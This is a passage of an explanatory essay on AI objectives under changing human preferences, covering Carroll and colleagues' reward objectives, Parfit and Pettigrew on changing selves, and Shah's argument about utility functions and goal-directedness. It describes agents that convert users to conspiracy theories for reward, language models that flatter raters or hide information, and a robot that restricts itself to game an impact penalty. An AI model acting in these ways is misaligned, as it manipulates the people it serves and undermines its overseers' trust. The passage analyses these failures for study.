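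Maximizing initial reward can also change people's preferences as a side effect of giving them what they first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He never tries on his own, but an assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10. A life of poetry is still best by his initial ratings, so the assistant keeps encouraging him indefinitely.

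Final reward is the other extreme. The agent maximises Σ R(x_t; θ_H), where θ_H is the user's cognitive state at the end. The motive is that people often judge best in hindsight. For Bob, this is worse than real-time reward because his initial objection no longer counts. Even with a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. With three steps, the scores are 300 and 30.

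Something similar can happen when companies train language models on human feedback. If raters compare finished answers, training rewards the answer they prefer after reading, so a model can earn more reward by flattering them or hiding information.

Carroll and colleagues also compare these objectives in a cooperative cooking game, where a person enjoys a job more the more she does it. At first she likes only delivering soup. But each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a person who loved carrying onions would get more enjoyment from every soup. A robot maximising real-time or final reward has a reason to block the plates until she starts carrying onions. A robot maximising initial reward has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when carrying one would help the team, because she might come to like it.

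### Eight objectives and two users

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, p_t(θ) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at time t if the agent never did anything, and θ* is a cognitive state the designer picks. Bob starts in his natural state and the agent has at least three steps.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | What it does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
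|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_H) | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_0) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ p_t(θ) × R(x_t; θ) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(x_t; θ_t), using only policies that don't influence the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
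| Myopic reward | R(x_t; θ_t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(x_t; θ*) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; the policy must be at least as good as inaction by every θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives an odd result for Derek because his ambition returns when the assistant stops influencing him. The assistant makes him live as a poet for as long as possible, then stops just in time for an ambitious Derek to look back on it all with approval.

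The natural shifts reward is a response to lock-in. People change even without AI, so the agent judges each step by the ratings the person would have had by then without its influence. This gives no weight to any improvement beyond that natural course. It also doesn't prevent the agent from influencing people. Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the agent uses his ambitious ratings and pushes him into poetry.

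Constrained real-time reward forbids the agent from influencing the person's preferences and judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that time. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this leaves the agent with nothing to do. It would also rule out much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use those to change.

The idea behind myopic reward is that an agent that ignores future rewards won't try to change people for later gain. This works for Bob, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist brings more reward only later, but it fails with clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, though with a longer horizon a system might also learn to raise engagement by making users addicted.

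It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its owner keeps retraining the prediction model on the results. The recommender plans only one step ahead, but Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that maximises long-run watch time.

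Privileged reward suits a designer who knows which version of the person is right, perhaps an idealised version who is better informed and thinks more clearly. Somebody still has to choose that version, and philosophers have long disagreed about how to do so. Even the right choice can lead the agent to change the person into someone else, as the example of Derek's ambitious self shows.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every θ the person could reach. The agent then chooses a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy beats under one θ without doing worse under another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either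 career. An advantage over adding up real-time rewards is that the agent never has to compare one self's points with another's. But for Bob, only doing nothing qualifies, because natural Bob objects to any exposure.

The proof of dynamic consistency in the procrastinator's case also covers real-time, final, initial, natural shifts and privileged reward, because each is a fixed function of the history, provided the agent computes p_t(θ) once and keeps it. Apart from ties, the proof covers myopic reward too, because an agent that sums real-time rewards with steep enough exponential discounting makes the same choices. (Over an infinite series of steps, an agent maximising discounted real-time reward leaves natural Bob alone if its discount factor is below 0.55.) The proof does not cover constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, because they set conditions on a whole policy that, in general,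 no single history can meet or break.

An agent that maximises real-time reward is therefore just as consistent as one that maximises initial reward. But the real-time agent converts Bob and leaves Derek alone, while the initial-reward agent does the reverse.

The eight objectives do rule some behaviour out. Over three steps the agent has eight possible sequences of actions, but if Bob starts in his natural state, every objective has the agent either always show him conspiracy theories or never show him any. None would have it convert him, restore him and convert him again. As in the work-and-play example, this weakens the vacuity objection, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should show Bob conspiracy theories, which is the question that matters most to him.

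### Turning the problem into an ordinary one

Carroll and colleagues turn any DR-MDP into an ordinary Markov decision process by storing the whole past in the state and giving a reward of U(ξ) at the end. The best policies are exactly the same in both problems, because a policy produces each history with the same probability and receives U(ξ) for it in both. Requiring the agent to be consistent therefore does little to determine which U it should use.

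Bob's example has eight possible histories over three steps. In the history where the agent shows him conspiracy theories every time, the reward at the last step is 100 if the designer chose real-time reward, 300 for final reward and −300 for initial reward. The method works with any of these numbers, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It can also be computationally demanding, since 30 steps produce more than a billion histories. Some objectives need far less memory, and for real-time reward it is enough to add Bob's current cognitive state.

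That shortcut suggests an objection to the whole framework, which is that the designer could treat Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step, the designer has chosen real-time reward without defending that choice. Otherwise, they say, the reward function is still undecided and the original question remains.

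In their own framework, each R(x; θ) rates what happens in the world, so Bob can't directly rate a change from one cognitive state to another. A utility function over histories, U(ξ), could do so because ξ records every θ. It could, for instance, penalise any conversion brought about by deception, however much Bob liked the result. Kanwal and Tran argue for a similar approach, in which designers regulate how preferences develop and require, among other things, that people endorse the changes on reflection and that manipulation stays within bounds. The designer would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, which is a more specific question than which Bob to obey.

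### The personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy for the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and won't welcome it.

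These are Bob's numbers with the names changed. Many people who would protect Bob from the agent would let the trainer nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues are themselves unsure about her, since nudging someone who has asked to be left alone may be paternalistic. But suppose for the sake of argument that the agent should respect natural Bob and energised Diana. They argue that nobody could then work out the right behaviour from the mathematical structure alone:

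1. The two problems have the same actions, the same transitions and the same rewards.
2. A rule that uses only these things must therefore treat them alike.
3. Whatever it does, it will be wrong about Bob or wrong about Diana.

The argument works against general rules such as real-time reward or initial reward, which don't depend on the user's name. It doesn't rule out a utility function that could handle both people. If an agent might meet either of them, the history records which one it met, and U(ξ) could give conversion a low score for Bob and a high score for Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer can do this for simple examples. They worry about systems such as social media feeds, which influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, so nobody can write a separate rule for each case.

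The obvious reply is that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves out the facts that make us judge them differently. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, whereas exercise does give people energy. Diana may also have hired the trainer to push her, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. The two problems are no longer identical once the history includes such facts.

Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on this incompleteness. But they argue that in practice it will be very hard to collect every morally relevant fact, and especially hard to capture those facts in the rewards people report. Two situations that call for opposite treatment could easily produce the same reported rewards.

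The reply refutes the claim that the right answer can't be identified even in principle, since a fuller description would separate the two cases. But a designer who adds facts about truth and consent also needs a rule for how they affect the score, and the ratings don't provide one. Suppose both Bob and Diana had consented in advance to whatever the agent does to them. Adding Bob's consent to the history lets U depend on it, but somebody still has to decide how much it should count and whether it is enough to justify converting him.

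### Baselines that move with the agent

Several of the eight objectives refer to a baseline, either the person's first cognitive state or what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. So far the agent has fixed this baseline on the first day, but it could also recompute it at every step.

Research on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an agent from causing side effects, gives a reason for caution. In one example, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized whenever a move changes how soon it could reach a red button, compared with standing still at that moment. Being n moves from the red button has a value of p × γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor, and the penalty for each move is the size of the change in that value. The robot starts seven moves from the red button, and the direct route to the blue one brings it within three moves of the red one before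 leading away again. The total penalty is therefore 2p(γ³ − γ⁷), or about 0.60p if γ is 0.8.

Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for 40 turns, with no other penalty for doing so. The red button lies to the south, so it is then 43 moves away, and the robot incurs a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ⁴³), about 0.21p. After that it can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because no move changes when it could reach the red one. The robot never had the goal of reaching the red button. It restricts its future choices only to change the baseline they are compared with when the penalty is calculated.

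An agent that gives something up to restrict itself is usually time-inconsistent, but it is less clear that this robot is. If the state records whether the block is on, the penalty is an ordinary reward for each step and the robot keeps to its plan. The problem is then what the designer chose to penalise. Fixing the baseline on the first day doesn't remove the robot's incentive to restrict itself either, since it could still reduce its penalty by making sure it can't reach the red button in under seven turns.

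Natural shifts reward does make the agent inconsistent. Suppose the agent first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, and that he would return to his natural state by the next step if it did nothing. The agent then judges today's action by converted Bob's ratings and all later actions by natural Bob's. Its best plan is to show him conspiracy theories today and stop tomorrow, which over three steps is worth 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. With a fixed baseline, it follows this plan. But if it recomputes the baseline tomorrow, Bob will still be a conspiracy theorist because of what it did today. Like the procrastinator, it then makes the same plan again each day and never stops. By the first day's standard, the three steps are worth 100 − 100 − 100 = −100.

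The designer could restore consistency by having the agent add up the scores it will give each action when it takes that action. But a baseline recomputed at each step always starts from Bob as he is at that step, so this sum is the same as real-time reward. The agent would again keep to its plans and, given three steps, would convert Bob if he started in his natural state.

Initial reward has the same weakness. If every day counts as the first, the agent always plans by the person's current ratings, which is why Alice's assistant locked her app and then unlocked it. Carroll and colleagues work out that such an agent would encourage Derek while he is ambitious and stop when he is unhappy. His ambition returns once the assistant stops, so he would spend his life starting and abandoning poetry.

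ParetoUD leaves Bob and Derek alone no matter when it computes its baseline, but recomputing the baseline partway through a plan can undo a trade between a person's selves. Suppose Alice's assistant plans a day at a spa followed by a day at a street-food market. Compared with staying at home, health-conscious Alice rates the days at +10 and −5, and indulgent Alice rates them at −5 and +10. Each gains 5 from the whole trip, so it qualifies, although neither day would qualify alone. If the assistant recomputes its baseline after the spa, it compares the market with going home now. Health-conscious Alice objects, so the assistant cancels the market, and indulgent Alice ends up 5 worse off than if she had never had an assistant. Constrained real-time reward can fail in a similar way when chance is involved, because a plan may leave the overall probability of each cognitive state unchanged but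 still change those probabilities after particular events.

None of this affects real-time, final and privileged reward, because they have no baseline to recompute. Two of these three are the objectives that convert Bob.

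## A nobleman who asks his wife to hold him to his youthful ideals

Bob disliked the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, but nobody had promised to prevent it. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who asks his wife to promise to hold him to his ideals. He is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse consent, even if he is the one who asks for it. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man making the request as his corrupted later self. She promises. In middle age, with his ideals gone, he asks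 her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

Parfit doesn't name the couple, but Pettigrew (2018) calls them Pyotr and Anna when he retells the story in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Anna is an agent whose principal, Pyotr, has changed, and the history contains both of his instructions.

### Three ways to score what Anna does

To give Anna more than one decision, suppose that the document needs her signature as well as Pyotr's, and that she can later revoke it for all of the land, half of it or none. Young Pyotr values giving all the land away at 10, half at 8 and none at 0. Older Pyotr values keeping all of it at 10, half at 8 and none at 0. The lawyer charges a fee, worth one point to either Pyotr, for the document and again for revoking any part of it. Anna is sure that Pyotr's ideals will fade.

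| What Anna does | Young Pyotr's score | Older Pyotr's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sign, so he keeps the land | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Signs, then refuses to revoke | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Signs, then revokes half | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Signs, then revokes everything | −2 | 8 | 3 |

If Anna always serves the husband she has at the time, she signs for young Pyotr, intending to refuse later. In middle age she compares values of −1, 6 and 8, and revokes everything. This is the same problem as with Alice's ordering app. Pyotr keeps the land he would have kept anyway but pays two fees, and both versions of him rate this two points below never signing.

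Each column of scores can instead serve as a fixed utility function over histories. If Anna honours the first instruction, she uses young Pyotr's column, signs the document and refuses to revoke it. If she honours the latest instruction, she uses older Pyotr's column and never signs, even when young Pyotr pleads with her to. If she weighs both equally, she signs and later revokes half. By the proof from the procrastinator's case, none of these plans looks worse to her when Pyotr reaches middle age. But the peasants get all the land under the first function, none under the second and half under the third. The first two functions closely resemble initial and final reward. As in the procrastinator's case, honouring the first instruction has the drawback that the earliest preferences decide everything.

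### Averaging over a person's selves

Pettigrew defends a general version of the average. He came to the problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child, since he knew that parenthood might change what he valued. His proposal treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, and gives each history s the score

U(s) = Σ α_i(s) × U_i(s).

Here U_i(s) is the utility that the self at time i in history s assigns to that history. The weights α_i(s) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then chooses the act with the highest expected score, using present beliefs about which history will follow. Pettigrew averages utilities but not beliefs, because a reasonable person's present beliefs already take account of what earlier selves learned, while present values don't take account of earlier values in the same way.

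In one of his examples, Aneri has to choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She now rates conservation at 5 and policing at 3, but if she joined the police she would come to rate policing at 10. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. Policing then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

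The result can depend on how finely the histories are described. In Pettigrew's example, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both value staying at home at 0. Maura would rate a biography of the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure the film is a biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent sure it is a drama. Each therefore expects a value of 1 from "seeing *Washington*", so the average favours going. But if they average their ratings for each kind of film separately, each kind gets −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew responds by describing histories so fully that no further detail would matter to any past, present or possible future self. For Anna, this means that if either Pyotr cares whether she keeps her word, the history has to include whether she did.

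### Comparing one self's points with another's

Like real-time reward in Bob's case, averaging requires a point to mean the same for both selves. But the unit of each self's utility is arbitrary, so we could double all of older Pyotr's scores without changing his preferences. The averages would then become 10, 3.5, 9 and 7, and Anna would no longer sign.

Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale. One, from the economist John Harsanyi, is to imagine being each person in turn. Anna would ask whether she would rather be young Pyotr with the land given away or older Pyotr owning the land, and which gambles between such positions she would accept. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this reliably for selves whose values are very different from their own. But Anna has lived with Pyotr at both ages, so she may be better able to do it than he was at 20.

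Another method, the zero-one rule, sets everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. In the table, both men's scores span 11 points, so the rule changes nothing. But suppose older Pyotr starts to daydream about becoming tsar, which he would value at 43 and the young socialist at 0. His scores now span 44 points, so each point counts a quarter as much as before. Refusing to revoke then averages about 4.4 and revoking half about 3.8, so he loses the rest of his land because of the daydream. Pettigrew objects to the rule for similar reasons. In his example, a man imagines ever more horrible outcomes, and the rule implies that he gets more and more value from a lemon ice cream. Pettigrew thinks a related method can work, and Anna needs some such method if she wants to average.

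### Weights that move with the present

Fixed weights keep Anna consistent, but the most natural weights change over time. Parfit argues that it can be rational to care less about a future self who is less connected to one's present self by shared memories, beliefs, intentions and character. Pettigrew suggests that people may set their weights partly by these connections and partly by how close another self's values are to their present ones. Both measures compare other selves with the present self, so the weights shift as the present self changes.

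Suppose Anna always gives a weight of 0.9 to the Pyotr she is living with and 0.1 to the other. While he is young, signing and then refusing to revoke scores 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, the highest of the four options, so she signs. When he is middle-aged, refusing scores 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, revoking half scores 6, and revoking everything scores 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 8 = 7. She therefore revokes everything, which both the young and the middle-aged Pyotr rate below never signing. If she had foreseen this, she would not have signed, and the peasants would still not have received the land young Pyotr wanted them to have.

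Pettigrew accepts that changing weights make a person exploitable in this way but denies that this makes the person irrational. His example is someone who prefers a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning and one to *In the Heights* in the afternoon, and who would pay a little for each switch. He argues that such a person may never be offered both trades. Keeping one preference all day would avoid the loss but do worse in other situations, such as when the person holds the afternoon's preference all day and can choose only in the morning.

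This defence is less convincing in Anna's case. Pyotr has warned her that he may make both requests, so she has good reason to expect them. The wasted money also belongs to the principal, as it does with Alice's assistant.

Anna could avoid the loss by fixing the weights permanently. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do so is to make them equal. One of his two objections to requiring equal weights is that a person who gives distant selves as much say as the present one may feel alienated from the resulting decisions. That matters less for Anna, who isn't one of Pyotr's selves.

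His other objection also applies to agents. Suppose someone with one past, one present and one future self lives under an oppressive regime, and all three selves rate life there at 2. Activism would raise each rating to 6. The person could instead learn to love the regime. If the three selves have equal weight, learning to love it is the better choice when the future self would then rate life there above 14, since (2 + 2 + 14)/3 = 6. The recommender converted Bob for the same reason.

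### Whether past wishes still count

All of this assumes that young Pyotr's preferences should carry some weight after he has changed. Many philosophers would give them none. Pettigrew quotes Richard Brandt, who finds it strange to base a decision now partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

Parfit based the example of Derek the poet on his own youth. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. The desire then disappeared, although he never decided that poetry mattered less. Parfit expects most people to find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. But if a desire loses its force merely because it is past, it is hard to explain why future desires should count as much as present ones. A theory on which people should weigh their present and future desires equally but ignore their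 past ones needs some other justification.

Pyotr's case is different because his wish rested on an ideal he later rejected. Parfit finds it plausible that people can ignore such wishes once they have changed their minds, unless they regard the change as a corruption. He argues more generally that people must give priority to the values they accept now, since they can't treat what they believe worthless as equal to what they believe good. The young Pyotr can follow this advice by resisting his future self and the older Pyotr by dismissing his past one, so it doesn't help Anna choose between them unless she has her own view about who was right about the land.

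Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, asks what is best for a person whose choice will shape his preferences. Suppose you will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. Bykvist answers that only how you feel about a life while you are leading it matters. So if you would rate married life at 6 when married and single life at 4 when single, you should marry, even though you would rate single life at 7 when married.

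Pettigrew's formula follows the same principle in one respect, since it scores each history only by the selves who live in it. But in every row of Anna's table, Pyotr is first a young socialist and then a middle-aged landowner, so the principle excludes neither self. The principle probably favours the older man, who has to live with or without the estate. However, Bykvist is concerned with what is good for the person choosing, and young Pyotr didn't want to give his land away for his own benefit.

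Pettigrew's case for counting past wishes begins with the wishes of the dead. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, and few people would call it a mistake if she let her grandmother's hopes persuade her to go. He then compares her with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music, studied hard in case it didn't pay, and now wants only to do physics. She has a university place because her earlier selves studied. Pettigrew concludes that a self who has justly benefited from past selves' sacrifices owes it to them to give their preferences some weight. *Prudence and past selves* (2018) supports one step in this argument, that a person can still benefit a past self, and finds that standard theories of prudence are hard to reconcile with it.

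This argument does little to support the peasants' case, because young Pyotr gave up nothing for the man he became, and the estates came from his family. If young Pyotr deserves a say, it is more likely because of what he asked Anna to do.

### The request as part of the history

Parfit doubts that a request can stay binding just because it says to ignore later ones. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Similarly, people can normally release others from promises made to them, unless something such as addiction or extreme stress is clouding their judgement. So if the older Pyotr is thinking clearly, Anna can believe she is still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man who no longer exists.

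Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that this argument proves too much. If a person's selves are separate enough that older Pyotr can't release Anna, then young Pyotr had no right to give away older Pyotr's land. Anna has also changed over the twenty years, so her own promise may no longer bind her. And if losing his ideals counts as Pyotr's death, she is his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires. Beck also points out that Pyotr has kept many of his memories and character traits, so he may have kept some of his right to release her.

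A utility function over histories avoids this dispute because it can give weight to young Pyotr's request without treating him as a separate person. But it matters which fact gets the weight. Starting from the average in the first table, Anna could subtract 3 points whenever she makes the promise and breaks it. Or she could subtract 3 points whenever Pyotr asks her to hold him to his ideals and the peasants don't get all the land, whether or not she promised. Assume that she signs only if she also promises.

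| What Anna does | Average | With a penalty for a broken promise | With a penalty for an unmet request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sign | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Signs, then refuses to revoke | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Signs, then revokes half | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Signs, then revokes everything | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a broken promise would make Anna keep any promise she made. But she would foresee this and decline to promise, so young Pyotr would get nothing. Only the penalty for an unmet request makes her sign and then refuse. In both cases she keeps to her plan.

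A good reason to count such requests is that people sometimes know they will be tempted and want to be able to rely on someone else. If Anna ignored the request, she would treat a man who asked her to hold him to his ideals the same as a man who had those ideals but never asked. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi gives a reason for caution. People continually revise their values, which Bagchi considers a valuable trait, and binding commitments serve their older values at the expense of the updated ones. A penalty of 3 points allows for this better than an unbreakable rule would, because older Pyotr's gain could outweigh the penalty if he had a much stronger need for the land.

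Adding facts like this one brings back the vacuity objection. If Anna gives the two Pyotrs the same weights in every history, she can never prefer signing and then revoking everything to not signing, because both men rate signing and revoking two points lower. But Pettigrew's formula allows the weights to vary between histories. Anna could give all the weight to older Pyotr in the histories where she signs, and all of it to young Pyotr in the one where she doesn't. Signing and revoking everything, which means paying the lawyer twice, would then score 8, the highest of the four histories.

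The penalty for an unmet request is less arbitrary, because it reflects something people care about outside this example and can be tested on other cases. Suppose a young landlord fears that he will become a socialist, and asks his wife never to let him give his estate away. If the penalty for ignoring such requests is 3 points, it applies to his too. Someone who would hold Pyotr to his request but release the landlord from his is concerned about the peasants rather than the request, and should score the peasants' interests separately.

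## A robot that only twitches

Anna could make paying the lawyer twice her best plan by choosing her weights to fit it. A similar trick works for any agent. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used it in 2018 against a popular argument that a capable AI will avoid sure losses, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue goals that may conflict with ours. His counterexample is a robot that only twitches. It isn't trying to achieve anything, yet it perfectly maximises some utility function.

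### A utility function for every policy

As before, a policy π picks one action for every partial history h. Shah's function looks at each step separately. U(h, a) is 1 if a is the action that π takes after h, and 0 if it is any other action. The score of a complete history is the sum over its steps. If every history has H steps, the proof that π maximises this score is short:

1. Each step adds 0 or 1, so no policy can score more than H.
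2. An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step, however the world responds, so it scores H for certain. No policy can do better.
3. A policy that might depart from π scores at most H − 1 whenever it does, so its expected score is below H.

The third step makes π the only best policy, except that another policy may differ from it after histories that neither would ever reach.

A robot acts twice, and each time it can either twitch or rest. Its policy is to twitch first and then do the opposite of its first action. It therefore twitches and then rests, but if it had rested first, it would have twitched second.

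| What the robot does | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitches, then rests | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Twitches twice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rests, then twitches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rests twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot produces the history in the first row, which has the highest score. The robot has eight possible policies, because it has two options at the start, two after a twitch and two after a rest. The same method gives each policy its own utility function.

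The proof assumes that the robot can't change how long it runs. Suppose it could run for ten steps by spending the first one plugging itself in. It would lose the point for that step but get one for each of the other nine, scoring 9 instead of 2, so the twitching policy would no longer be best. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure from π solves this. But a small change in the function can turn a robot that only twitches into one that tries to keep itself running.

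### What is trivial and what isn't

How much the construction proves depends on what we know about the agent.

| What we know | Does some utility function over histories fit? |
|---|---|
| One history that the agent produced | Always |
| Its whole policy, if the policy never randomises | Always, and the function can make that policy the only best one |
| Its whole policy, if the policy randomises | Always, but in general only by making the agent indifferent |
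| Its preferences between lotteries over histories | Only if they satisfy the four axioms |

Any single history is optimal under a utility function that gives it 1 and every other history 0. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may like apples more than oranges, but the purchases fit equally well with a function that values exactly that sequence, or with one that gives every history the same score.

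Shah's construction is enough for a policy that never randomises. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a related result about agents that try to make some event happen at least once. If an observer can attribute any goal to the agent and any beliefs about its surroundings, then every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some combination of goal and beliefs. For each policy, one such combination has the agent believe that any other action would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that this will rarely be a useful way to explain a real agent.

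Suppose the robot twitches with probability 0.7 and rests otherwise. Its expected score is 0.7 times the score for twitching plus 0.3 times the score for resting. If one score were higher, the robot would do better by always choosing that action. So randomising can be optimal only if the scores are equal, in which case always twitching is just as good.

An agent with a poor memory can be an exception, as in a classic puzzle that McGregor and colleagues cite. A driver will pass two identical exits and won't remember at the second whether he has passed the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. If he drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit, he can expect 4 × 2/3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 1.33.

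The last row of the table is where expected utility theory has real content. Let A be the history in which the robot twitches and then rests, B the one in which it twitches twice, and C the one in which it rests twice. Suppose the robot prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. The first preference requires U(A) > U(B). The second requires

½U(B) + ½U(C) > ½U(A) + ½U(C),

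which means that U(B) > U(A). No function over histories can satisfy both, so the robot violates independence. It could also violate transitivity by ranking three complete histories in a circle, or completeness by having no ranking of two of them at all. A defender could still try to rescue the robot by redescribing the outcomes of the coin tosses, a move that philosophers have disputed for decades.

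Such violations are hard to find by watching an agent, because it lives through one history and can't go back to choose again between the same lotteries. We would have to ask it what it would choose, read its code or run copies of it.

### Money pumps need a standard of loss

Money pumps were supposed to expose incoherence through behaviour alone. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its behaviour looks just like that of Gustafsson's academic, who paid the dean three times to get his original job offer back.

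But the agent may care about when it has each item. Suppose it gives 5 points for having a banana after the first trade, 5 for a carrot after the second and 5 for an apple after the third. It gives nothing for any other item at those times, and a penny is worth one point. Making all three trades scores 15 − 3 = 12. Keeping the apple throughout scores 5, so the agent does better by paying three pence to make the trades.

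Calling the trades a sure loss assumes that the agent cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with. If it might also care about the sequence of trades, we can't tell from the trades alone whether it lost anything.

Richard Ngo, who supports Shah's conclusion, has found problems with the obvious response, which is to require utility to depend on the state of the world at a single moment. Many reasonable goals concern more than one moment. If a family wants someone to light a candle at a grave every night for a century, the state of the world on the last night may not show whether anyone missed a night. The requirement may not even rule out trading in circles. When the agent gets its apple back, it is slightly older and remembers the trades, so it is in a new state, and the axioms allow it to value that difference. Ngo concludes that we would do better to ask informally whether an AI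 pursues goals than to look for a formal test of coherence in its behaviour.

### Whether the function helps anyone predict the robot

Shah's function is a weak explanation because we can't write it down without already knowing the policy. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez compares using it to explaining an event by saying that the woman down the street is a witch. Fernandez accepts that every system maximises something, but proposes calling a system goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it.

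A chess program passes this test. We could predict its next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much easier to ask which move would help it win. The twitching robot fails because a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly. A program that modelled the whole world and then searched for the action with the highest score under Shah's function would be longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language affects such comparisons, but only by a fixed amount.

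Shah replied that this proves too much as an argument that AI is dangerous. Many people find it easiest to predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, but they have no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Another participant pointed out that the test may come too late to be useful. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out much of its behaviour, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us. Still, Shah saw little real disagreement with Fernandez, who bases the argument about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, as Shah had wanted people to do.

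*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a numerical version of the idea. It scores an agent by how well we can predict its behavior if we assume that it pursues a given utility function with some noise. The function might, for example, award +1 for getting some cheese and −1 otherwise. An agent that avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that finds it equally reliably, because both are equally predictable. One suggested correction makes the score negative for any agent that does worse than random.

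Such a measure is informative only if we choose the utility function independently of the behaviour. With Shah's function, we would predict both of the two-step robot's actions with certainty, so the robot would count as perfectly goal-directed.

### What the robot would do if the odds changed

Engineers can often find out what a system would do in situations that never arise. Some defenders of coherence arguments reply to Shah that this knowledge gives the theory content. Shah's utility function already covers what the robot would do after other histories, because a policy specifies those actions, but it doesn't cover what the robot would do if it faced different odds.

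Suppose a new robot twitches left or right, and then a lamp lights up red, green or blue. The robot's designers build in the odds for each setting. The history records only the twitch and the colour.

| Setting | If it twitches left | If it twitches right | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Twitches left |
| Second | Blue | Blue | Twitches left |
| Third | Red or blue, with equal odds | Green or blue, with equal odds | Twitches right |

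Unless the robot is just breaking ties, it doesn't maximise any single function of the twitch and the colour. For any utility function over these histories, the expected score of each twitch in the third setting is the average of its scores in the first two. If the robot maximised such a function, left would score higher than right in both of the first two settings, and therefore also in the third, where the robot actually twitches right.

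This reply is correct, but only because the history leaves out the odds. If a screen showed the robot the odds before each run, they would be part of its history. A utility function could then score "left, red" differently depending on the odds shown, and so fit all three choices.

Shah grants that the theory has content when we know this much about a system, or when we know which resources it needs but doesn't value for their own sake. He was criticizing an argument that assumes only that an AI is intelligent. We can't infer from that assumption what the AI would do if the odds changed, or what it would count as a waste.

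### Pressure from inside the agent

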